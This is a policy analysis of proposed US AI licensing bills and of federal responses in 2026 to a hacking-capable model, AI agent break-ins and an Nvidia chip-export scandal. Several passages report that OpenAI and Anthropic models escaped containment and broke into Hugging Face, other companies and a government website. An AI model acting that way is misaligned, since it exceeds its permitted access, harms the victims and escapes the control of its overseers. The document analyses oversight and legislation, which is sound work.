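*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
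|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | The government | The government, whose approval is needed before release | The Commerce Secretary |
| Limits on growth | None, but disclosure and audits when AI builds AI | No direct limit | CAISI can limit growth in capabilities or inputs |
| State laws | Overrides only weaker ones | Leaves stronger ones in place | Leaves stronger ones in place |

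Only MONITOR is a full release licence, requiring permission for every covered model. FRONTIER is the lightest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under SAFE, models would have to meet government standards, and testing would start before a company used a model internally. This early testing would have covered an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face attack, if the company had counted its own test as internal use.

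The revised FRONTIER Act restricts the states less than the July bill, which would have stopped them from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. SAFE is therefore the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party.

SAFE is also the first bill to directly address what its supporters call pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed. CAISI could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Compute is the most obvious input, so this clause could make SAFE a full compute governance measure.

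A limit on compute alone would only partly slow AI development. Suppose CAISI let developers double their training compute each year. If algorithms also became six times more efficient each year, effective compute would still grow 2 × 6 = 12 times a year. Under the older trend of compute doubling every six months, it would grow 4 × 6 = 24 times. The cap would probably slow growth somewhat more than this, because researchers need compute to discover better algorithms. A limit on capabilities would also cover gains from better algorithms, but developers still disagree about how to measure capabilities.

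Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after passage. If it became law in March 2027, its standards would apply from September 2028. At the same sixfold rate, a model that took 10^26 operations in March 2027 would by then take:

10^26 ÷ 6^1.5 ≈ 7 × 10^24

Eighteen months is only three months longer than the best case above and about as long as it took to register pathogen laboratories, though Hashim and colleagues reasonably call it a very long wait. Congress could set a shorter deadline, but that might not produce working tests any sooner.

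For the period before then, SAFE would create a power to issue emergency halting orders, available almost at once. The Commerce Secretary would have to use it without the new evaluators and standards, which is roughly how the administration came to ban Mythos and then reverse the ban. The July FRONTIER bill shows one way to limit such a power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, renewable only on fresh findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and then go to court. No other federal body could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, which would make it harder to repeat June's export letter to Anthropic.

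### A ban instead of a licence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the most restrictive proposal. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a permanent ban that a new Cabinet-level department would enforce. Sanders has proposed 20-year prison terms for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

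A ban, like a licence, needs a definition of the systems it covers and people to apply it, though it needs no application forms or standard of acceptable risk. The sponsors' summary covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). AI models already outdo most people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. A court would have to decide which tasks count, but developers would want to know before they train a model.

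Casar thinks slowing down isn't enough if the result is a system nobody can control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first.

### Is licensing a good idea?

Schiff mainly argues that companies can't restrain themselves while they compete. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he says there is too much profit motive and too much of a collective action problem. A developer that spends three months on tests falls behind one that doesn't, but a licensing requirement makes both wait.

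Anthropic keeps a newly trained frontier model out of research on its successors for 14 days, apart from safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. The company evidently thinks a longer wait is worthwhile but won't adopt one alone.

In the same article, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, objects that he expects the leading laboratories to use their many lawyers to write the rules and shut out everyone else. Revenue and spending thresholds partly answer this objection. A start-up would be exempt from the July bill's verification duty until it had spent $10 billion, and by then it could afford legal help. But it would face the heaviest duties just as it began to threaten the leaders, and investors would know that from the start.

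Le Pogam also complains that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off. Expiring orders and court review help with officials who are too harsh, but not with those who are too friendly to companies, and there is already some evidence of companies trying to shape the law. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, only a federal judge could halt a model under the bill, at the Commerce Department's request, and other agencies would lose any power to do so. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though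 weaker than FRONTIER.

Private verifiers add a second route to capture, because a developer would choose and pay its own examiner. Congress restricted auditors' consulting work after Enron because of a similar conflict. The July bill requires verifiers to disclose their funding, and Commerce could revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to be unsafe. SAFE's government evaluators wouldn't depend on the developer's fees, though some might hope for a job with the developer.

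The most serious objection to licensing is that tests for dangerous abilities are weak. If nobody can reliably tell whether a model is dangerous, a licence may only certify that the developer completed the paperwork. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, concludes in a statement from Capitol Releases that competing verifiers will do better than fixed rules. But competition could equally reward the verifiers that approve models most often. It would be safer to start by basing licences on what inspectors can already check, such as how well a company guards its model weights and whether it can shut a model down, and to add tests of dangerous abilities as those tests improve.

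Licensing could also slow down defenders. When Anthropic switched off Mythos in June, people who used it to find security holes went without it for 18 days, while attackers with other tools were unaffected. Officials could reduce this disruption by letting vetted hospitals, banks and software companies use a model before its general release, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Early access wouldn't help if officials had refused to let the model be trained.

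Some of the same people worry about China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. Delaying releases would shrink the real US lead only slightly, because Chinese companies would also wait longer for models to copy. Limiting compute or automated research would eliminate part of the lead, though probably not all of it. On this argument, a release licence is the safer choice for a country acting alone, even though it does less to slow the development of dangerous abilities.

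### Why licensing needs more agreement

Legislators can vote for tracking or reporting without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, but a vote for licensing means agreeing that some models should not exist or be sold, and that a particular office should decide which ones. Representative Sam Liccardo of California says that disclosure and outside audits already have support from both large developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The two groups are divided over letting an office refuse licenses, because each developer can imagine being refused.

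Licensing also requires more legislation from Congress, whereas tracking and reporting can start under existing powers. FRONTIER came from a broad AI draft that would have gone to as many as eight House committees. To avoid that, the drafters split it into 11 bills, and FRONTIER went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation, so supporters may need enough votes to override a veto. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Even if every Democrat voted for a licensing bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans if every member voted, and SAFE has only one Republican sponsor.

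California doesn't face the same obstacle. Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in both houses of its legislature, and Wiblin reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to carry out the state's plan. The plan includes independent testing during training and before deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Most of the leading American developers are based in California, so a state law could reach them before a federal one did, unless a court blocked it.

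## Which measures moved after the AI shocks of 2026, and which did not?

Three shocks in 2026 tested how the U.S. federal government responds to pressure. In the spring, Anthropic revealed a model that was unusually good at hacking. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and in October a scandal emerged over Nvidia chips and China. The White House responded to the first two mostly with voluntary schemes. After the third, BIS issued a binding rule in under three weeks, and three chip bills are now close to becoming law.

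| | Mythos | Break-ins by AI agents | Nvidia and Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count starts | Early April | 23 July | 29 October |
| Main framing | Cybersecurity | Companies' responsibility for their own models | Chinese access to American technology |
| Already available | Voluntary testing agreements | A testing framework under way, and new bills that members disputed | Export powers, and three bills in the Senate's defence package |
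| Main voluntary step | Executive order on testing, about 8 weeks | White House accord, 68 days | Nvidia's tracking requirement, 32 days |
| First binding federal step | Export letter to Anthropic, about 9 weeks | None after 135 days | BIS rule, 17 or 18 days |

### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to a handful of large technology and Wall Street companies. By early June the model had found 6,202 serious security holes in open-source software, by the company's count. Mythos led the administration to speed up AI policy work it had already begun, according to Business Standard. Officials saw the model as a threat to American networks but also wanted federal agencies to use it to find their own weaknesses.

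The Trump administration considered requiring government approval for new models, and an earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days for each review. Technology companies lobbied against parts of the draft, and David Sacks reportedly objected to President Trump in person. In late May Trump called off the signing at the last minute, partly because he feared the order would hurt the United States in its race with China. The version he signed on 2 June made the review voluntary and cut the maximum to 30 days.

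Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other partners. Officials can also help choose those partners, such as banks or power companies that need to fix their defences first. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set this up.

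The order contains no compute threshold, so it can cover efficient models that are dangerous even though they took less than 10^26 operations to train. However, the tests are classified, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

One clause says that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for new models, but officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to require Anthropic to get a licence.

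Voluntary testing was also the easiest to start, because Commerce's testing office, CAISI, already had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if officials define covered models too narrowly.

### What followed the break-ins

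In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. By 23 July the White House was monitoring the attack, as Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. Anthropic then confirmed three break-ins by its own models. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI model had got into files on a government website.

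The White House finished its testing framework in early August, less than two weeks after 23 July. The June order had set that deadline, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, so the timing does not show a quick response to the break-in. The government chose not to publish the framework, a decision that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called "baffling", according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. It was still secret on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

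Congress responded with bills. Besides the FRONTIER Act, the law firm Buchanan lists a plan from Senator Mark Warner to require testing before a model is widely released, and the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. The Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. It would generally cover models built with at least $100 million of computing power by companies with at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue. Defying a shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day.

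None of these bills has become law. On 29 July Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, postponed a session on AI bills because the two parties could not agree on a package. The chairman of the House committee responsible for FRONTIER said the committee might not get to the bill before the November election.

Next, on 29 September, 68 days after the start of the count, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a one-page accord. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

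The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord states only that turning those promises into law may make sense "over time". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to antitrust claims, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Protecting companies that coordinate on safety from such claims would require a law.

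On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it adopted a charter and asked the president's science council to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The task force also told AI developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

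The charter reportedly covers whether developers should have a legal duty to report security breaches and hacking by their systems (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Such a duty would close much of the gap that California found in its own law after the Hugging Face attack. But Clayton has argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI harms, and he rejects a pause in development (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). If the deadline runs from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, more than six months after the break-in. Congress would still have to enact any new duty the report recommended.

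California did adopt something binding. Crowell & Moring describes new state laws, signed in October, that set up a process for validating AI auditors.

### Has voluntary testing become approval?

The best evidence comes from GPT-5.6, which two White House offices asked OpenAI in late June to release first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", beginning with 20 partners. A source claimed that officials had warned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos*).

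After tests by CAISI, a source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official responded that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly two days later, and Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the government (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

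According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described the limited release as voluntary but said this was not how it preferred to launch models. No law required OpenAI to wait, but two weeks before making its request, the government had effectively taken Anthropic's best models off the market. On 26 June, the day OpenAI began its limited release, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a second letter that allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions on Fable, according to the law firm Mayer Brown. Another developer could reasonably conclude that refusing a voluntary request might lead to an order.

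The US government now expects early access to new models. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official described this as policy for "every new frontier model" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and by October it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*), so the policy has at least had exceptions.

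Google's case is less clear. The day after the accord, it announced that it would give the US government early access to Argon and initially release it only to vetted cybersecurity experts (Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). Google didn't want hackers to misuse the model, so it might well have done this without government pressure.

Voluntary review of the strongest American models probably works much like approval, at least while developers believe that an export letter could follow a refusal. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the government can also pressure developers through contracts, research funding and access to classified work. A developer that released a model over the government's objection would test whether review really works like approval,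 but there is no known case of that.

This arrangement appeared within a month of the June order, whereas a licensing law would need at least 15 months to produce its first decisions. But companies have no published standard to meet and no regular route of appeal, and officials can drop the practice as quietly as they started it. Like a release licence, it may also miss models that companies use only internally.

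### Nvidia and Megaspeed

According to Lau and colleagues, the scandal began with a *New York Times* article of 29 October about Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed. The article reported that American intelligence officials regarded her as a Chinese intelligence asset who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips and already faced allegations of helping to send restricted ones to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and China denies that Alice Huang is a spy.

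Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November, resigned on the 12th, and returned on the 23rd after Trump lobbied the board. By then the scandal had widened from his conduct to the government's export policy. On 19 November, a House committee chairman released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by May, the latest month in the records.

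BIS released its rule on rented chips on 15 November (16 November according to Lau and colleagues), 17 days after the story broke. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November, 25 days after the story broke.

The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports that the authorities had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Commerce could have listed the company at any time after it had enough evidence, so the 25 days measure how long officials took to decide once the case was public.

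The scandal also strengthened the cabinet members who had wanted to limit China's access to chips, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saw merit in keeping Chinese companies dependent on American ones, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump’s truce*. After the story broke, Bessent publicly criticised Commerce for failing to act on Megaspeed, and the Treasury and the National Security Council then directed BIS to write its rule.

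### How three chip bills reached the defence bill

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track advanced chips abroad. The AI Overwatch Act would treat chip sales to countries such as China more like arms sales, letting Congress block a licence. It would also ban sales to those countries of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely. Eastland reported on 4 December that the sales ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent one in an updated draft.

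Under the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, the United States would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then apply its own controls to foreign companies' sales to China. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines in China, but the current version would require them to get American permission. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, and European leaders have urged Washington not to go ahead.

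All three bills were well advanced before the scandal.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Senator Tom Cotton introduces the Chip Security Act |
| March 2026 | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approves it by 42 votes to 0 |
| 14 July 2026 | Senate Democrats block debate on the NDAA over its cost and the Iran war |
| 15 July | Senate leaders plan to include all three chip bills in their package of NDAA amendments |
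| 22 July | The House passes its own NDAA by 219 votes to 206 |
| 29 October | The Nvidia scandal breaks |
| 9 November | The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promises to work to keep the chip provisions |
| 3 December | Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed, agrees to all three |

The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported the Senate plan 106 days before the scandal and noted that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three bills with support from both parties. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported the House vote and the failed Senate debate.

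In July, the White House had not taken a public position on the three bills, and technology companies opposed all of them. By 9 November, the White House had added remote-access language to the AI Overwatch Act and given technical advice on the MATCH Act, but had still not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. By then, the bills' sponsors were citing Nvidia or Megaspeed as a reason to pass them.

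The scandal therefore sped up measures that Congress had prepared over many months. The previous year, Congress had left another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the final defence bill. Without the events of November, the three bills might have failed too.

The MATCH Act also supports Kingdon's account of how advocates use new crises to promote old proposals. The bill's supporters used the Megaspeed scandal to promote it, although the company's alleged offence involved finished chips and stricter rules on Dutch and Japanese machines would not have prevented it.

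On 5 December none of this was law. Congressional leaders expected to release the final defence bill within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it, and Trump would have to decide whether to sign it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. That now looks low, because the article appeared on the day Scott agreed, and the White House has since signalled support for some of the measures.

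Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to accept almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its military spending. Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within days. If he signs this year's bill by the end of December, it will become law at most 63 days after the scandal, slightly faster than the airport security law after September 11. That would be about 19 months after the Chip Security Act was introduced.

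### Why did chip measures move further?

Some possible explanations rely on differences between chips and models that existed long before October. Those differences may explain why chip measures went further, but only something that changed in the autumn can explain when the measures moved.

Republicans who generally dislike regulating AI companies could support the chip bills as a way to keep American technology from China's military. The same rivalry worked against regulating models. Trump hesitated over the June order partly because of the race with China, and Clayton makes a similar argument against a pause. The rivalry probably explains much of the contrast between chip and model measures. It can't explain the timing, because concern about China had not saved the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

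FRONTIER and the chip bills had both been drafted before the Hugging Face attack became public. FRONTIER's sponsors had published their first draft only weeks earlier, and members of both parties had criticised it. The chip bills had already been through committee. Having a text isn't enough, though, since Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill on testing models has not passed either. By December the chip bills also had the consent of every leader and committee chairman who could have kept them out of the defence bill.

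Existing powers explain the BIS rule and the Entity List decision well, but they had little to do with the progress of the three bills. They also explain why the first binding measure against a model developer was an export letter. The White House could have gone further in July by using the Defense Production Act to require incident reports from AI developers, as Biden had used it to require reports on training runs, but it chose an accord instead.

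The defence bill gave the chip measures a way through Congress without separate votes. Supporters of model rules could have tried the same route. The House version already includes a programme for recording AI incidents within the Defense Department, so a defence bill can include AI safety measures if enough members support them.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections on 3 November, five days after the scandal broke. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that this gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms of chip controls before they lost control in January. Supporters of model rules, by contrast, may have had less reason to accept a weak compromise in December, because they could expect a friendlier Congress in January. The scandal and the elections came so close together that their effects are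 hard to separate.

Nvidia's weakness is the explanation that best fits the timing. The company had led the lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, and Senator Banks said it spent $5 million on it. After Huang resigned, Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value. On 1 December Huang conceded under oath that some of Nvidia's chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times. OpenAI and Anthropic suffered no comparable loss of standing after the break-ins, and their leaders signed an accord at the White House two months later.

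Most likely, the prepared texts and concern about China brought the chip bills close to passage, and Nvidia's troubles and the elections then weakened the remaining resistance. But there are more possible causes than cases, so we can't tell from the evidence how much each one mattered, or whether the bills would have succeeded without one of them.

The three cases are not independent. The June order set the deadline for the August framework, and by the time of the Nvidia scandal, voters and legislators had heard months of news about AI systems breaking into computers. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The same scandal might have drawn a much weaker response in 2024.

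All three shocks also happened under a president who prefers voluntary agreements with AI companies. Another president might have made reporting compulsory within weeks of the July break-in. In Europe, where the Commission can already restrict a dangerous model, the contrast between chips and models might even be reversed. None of the three shocks killed anyone, so they are weak evidence of how Congress would react to an AI disaster with many victims.

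It is also too early to conclude that the break-ins led to no binding federal rule. When past disasters led to a law, the median lag was about 385 days. For the Hugging Face attack, that would be August 2027.

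## What slows, weakens or reverses reform after a crisis?

Opponents can stop a reform before it passes. They did so last year with a measure similar to the chip bills now in the defence package, which have survived the stage at which it failed. After a reform passes, it can still fail because the responsible agency has too few staff, a court blocks it, a new president drops it or foreign customers buy elsewhere. Most of these obstacles grow as public attention fades.

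### Lobbying

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its defence bill, according to Newsmax. The House bill had no such provision (Nextgov/FCW, *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it*, 2025), so negotiators could drop it without either chamber voting against it.

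The White House worked against the GAIN AI Act for months. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that David Sacks urged Senate Republicans in September to remove it. By 20 November, White House officials were asking members of Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Jensen Huang visited the Capitol on 3 December, and negotiators left the act out that week (Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*).

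Nvidia had four lobbyists in 2022 and 34 in 2025, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Its spending on federal lobbying rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.95 million in 2025, by Issue One's count. That total covers every issue Nvidia lobbied on, so Senator Banks's claim that the company spent $5 million against a single bill looks too high. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) puts the 2025 total at $6 million, possibly because it also counts outside firms.

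These are small sums for Nvidia. Its sales of less advanced chips to China brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. At that rate, those sales bring in $5 million in less than five hours.

But money doesn't fully explain the result. It is also easier to keep a disputed measure out of a large bill than to get one in. Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, but it was left out of the defence bill. That same week, a coalition of technology companies failed to get a ban on state AI laws into the same bill, even with Sacks's support.

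This year's chip measures started from the same weak position because only the Senate's bill contained them (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). In late September, Nvidia and AMD reportedly asked the administration to get Congress to drop them (Asianet Newsable, *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*). Nvidia spent a record $2.15 million on lobbying that quarter, but the negotiators kept the measures.

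The White House's decision to stop fighting the bills was a bigger change than any shift in congressional support, though the scandal and the elections probably influenced that decision. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, despite Sacks's opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). If the bills pass, Nvidia's lobbying will have delayed new chip limits by about a year.

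Lobbying also continues after a law passes, when officials write the detailed rules. In the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported lobbying on the AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts and on changes to existing export regulations. It lobbied the Commerce and Treasury departments, among other offices. Coffee's account of financial reform predicts that companies do best at the rule-writing stage, because few voters are watching.

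### Committees and states

The Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee oversee export controls, while the Armed Services Committees negotiate the defence bill. Each chairman can therefore hold up a chip measure that the others support. Tim Scott of the Banking Committee consented only on the day he chaired a televised hearing with Huang.

Responsibility for AI models is even more scattered. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work on AI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen prefers a joint one with the House. Some Democrats who expect to chair committees in January worry that either panel would complicate bills they are already working on.

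Van Hollen would leave near-term bills with the existing committees, which answers most of that objection. He would also like a quicker route to the Senate floor for any bill that committee members from both parties widely back. That would probably save more time than a new panel, since a bill can clear committee and then wait years for a vote, as the rail safety bill did.

The dispute over state law is harder to settle. In 2025, Republicans tried to use a tax-and-spending bill to bar states from regulating AI, but the Senate voted overwhelmingly to remove the ban, according to Quartz. When supporters tried to add the ban to the defence bill in December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). Later that month, President Trump ordered a task force to be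 set up to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group.

Companies reasonably complain about having to comply with many different sets of rules. States can reply that Congress has offered to remove their rules without passing its own. As long as this continues, a vote on a federal safety bill is also a vote on state power. A similar argument over state power held up oil spill legislation before the Exxon Valdez.

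But the dispute has delayed federal law much more than state law. New York and Illinois both adopted AI safety laws after Trump's order. The dispute also matters more for reporting and licensing than for tracking exported chips, which has always been a federal responsibility.

### Can BIS do the work?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which would have to run the new chip rules, has grown without much planning. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that its funded positions rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, and that the bureau had not planned its workforce as a whole since 2016. The Commerce Department agreed that BIS needed a long-term plan, then told GAO in December 2025 that it did not intend to respond further.

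The table shows BIS's funding and positions for 2026 and its request for 2027. The total budget comes from Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, and the other figures come from testimony by BIS head Kessler (2026) in *FY27 BIS Budget*.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
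| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that enforcement staff were "spread too thin" and had more cases than they could handle. An agency head asking for money has a reason to say so, but the number of inspections supports him. In fiscal year 2025, BIS made 1,840 checks on exported goods in 73 countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. Its officers abroad did about 88% of them. There were 12 such officers in June 2025 (Axios (2025)), so each did roughly 135 checks a year:

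1,840 × 0.88 ÷ 12 ≈ 135

At that pace, 25 officers could do about 3,400 checks a year and 65 could do about 8,800. Those checks would have to cover every kind of controlled export, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. If Congress approves the request, BIS could inspect large foreign data centres regularly, but it would first need to hire and train people.

Export licensing has also become slower. In fiscal year 2023, BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. In 2025 it processed about 30,500 in an average of 62 days. BIS replies that 62 days is well within the 90-day legal benchmark, that the 2024 average was 60 days, and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work.

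The average covers only applications that BIS has finished. Some unfinished ones have been pending for one to two years, according to *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), a survey by the US-China Business Council, an industry group. The annual report doesn't count pending applications, so the size of the backlog is unclear.

More staff may not solve this. One current and two former employees told NPR that Kessler personally screens every application because he fears making a wrong decision (WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026)). Kate Koren, who left BIS in January, blames mixed signals from the White House about whether to restrict exports to China or promote them.

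Some of the inaction appears to be deliberate. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that BIS had added no entries to the Entity List since 9 October 2025, compared with 465 in 2023. Warren is a political opponent of the administration, but the letter also cites a Reuters report that officials had held off listing more than 100 companies they considered security risks.

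BIS's civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Large fines may deter established companies but do little against a shell company that has already closed.

Under the November rule on rented chips, data centres already over the limit need a licence from BIS by 17 February 2027. If BIS takes as long as it did on average last year, they must apply by 17 December to get an answer in time, less than a month after the rule took effect. BIS could extend the deadline or process the largest data centres first. If it does neither, many operators will have to cut off Chinese customers or risk breaking the rule while they wait.

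### Courts

For forty years, American courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, although Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency.

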